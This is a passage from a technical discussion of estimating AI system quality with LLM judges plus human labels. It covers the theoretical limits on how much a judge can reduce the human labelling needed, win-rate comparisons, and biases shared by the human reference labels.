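An example shows why the correlation is so low. A system gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge marks 90 of the 100 correctly. At best, the judge rejects all ten wrong answers but also rejects ten right ones. Half of its rejections are then mistakes, ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. If the judge's ten mistakes are split evenly between right and wrong answers, ρ² is 0.20 and each label is worth only 1.25. The correlation is low in both cases because the judge makes as many mistakes as the system does.

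In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU it was often well below two. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped, but the factor still did not exceed the limit when the system was better than the judge.

The theorem has limits that matter for close comparisons, since it covers the score of only one system and assumes that judging is about as hard as answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, each human label could be worth up to four. This might happen with mathematical proofs that are easier to check than to find. Dorner and colleagues also assume that people label a random sample. They found that dividing the items into groups and sampling from each rarely made a label worth more than two for the best models.

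The condition on accuracy usually fails in side-by-side comparisons of close systems, because the system's score is its win rate. That is near 50%, and any useful judge agrees with people more often than that. The general bound still applies. If a judge's errors favour neither side in an even match, ρ is twice its agreement rate minus one. Agreement of 80% gives ρ = 0.6 and makes each human label worth about 1.6 labels, and the judge needs about 85% agreement to make each one worth two. GPT-4 agreed with experts at roughly that rate on MT-Bench, where Dorner and colleagues found factors below two.

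### Bias in the human labels

All these methods estimate the average rating humans would give if the same kind of rater scored every output under the same instructions. They correct the metric's departures from that average, but not any bias in the average itself. Chaganty and colleagues point out that changing the question raters answer also changes the quantity the method estimates. Their switch from scoring summaries to editing them therefore produced more consistent data, but about a slightly different quantity.

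Suppose A is better than B by 0.5 points on the standard users care about, but raters give B an extra point for its tidy headings. With the 500 rated texts and the standard deviation of 20 points used above, B would wrongly score higher on human ratings alone 71% of the time. Adding a metric with a correlation of 0.6 makes the estimate more precise, which raises this error rate to 75%.

Tests against the same labels cannot detect this. Gao and colleagues' intervals contain the truth 95% of the time because they define the truth as WMT's human scores. The same problem makes corrections for a particular bias hard to evaluate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction for length on Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 had ranked seven answers to each prompt. The method recovered 58% of the top two answers without the correction and 52% with it, because GPT-4 also rewards longer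 answers. Correcting for the judge's preference helped on a dataset whose human labels did not share it. A correction can therefore look harmful either because it removes useful information or because it removes a bias that the reference shares.

An evaluator who distrusts crowdworkers can correct their ratings in the same way as a metric's scores, by having crowdworkers rate many outputs and experts rate a random sample of them. Dorner and colleagues note that their results also cover this case, so crowdworkers whose judgments are less accurate than the system's answers can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half. The corrected scores reflect the experts' preferences, including any that users do not share.
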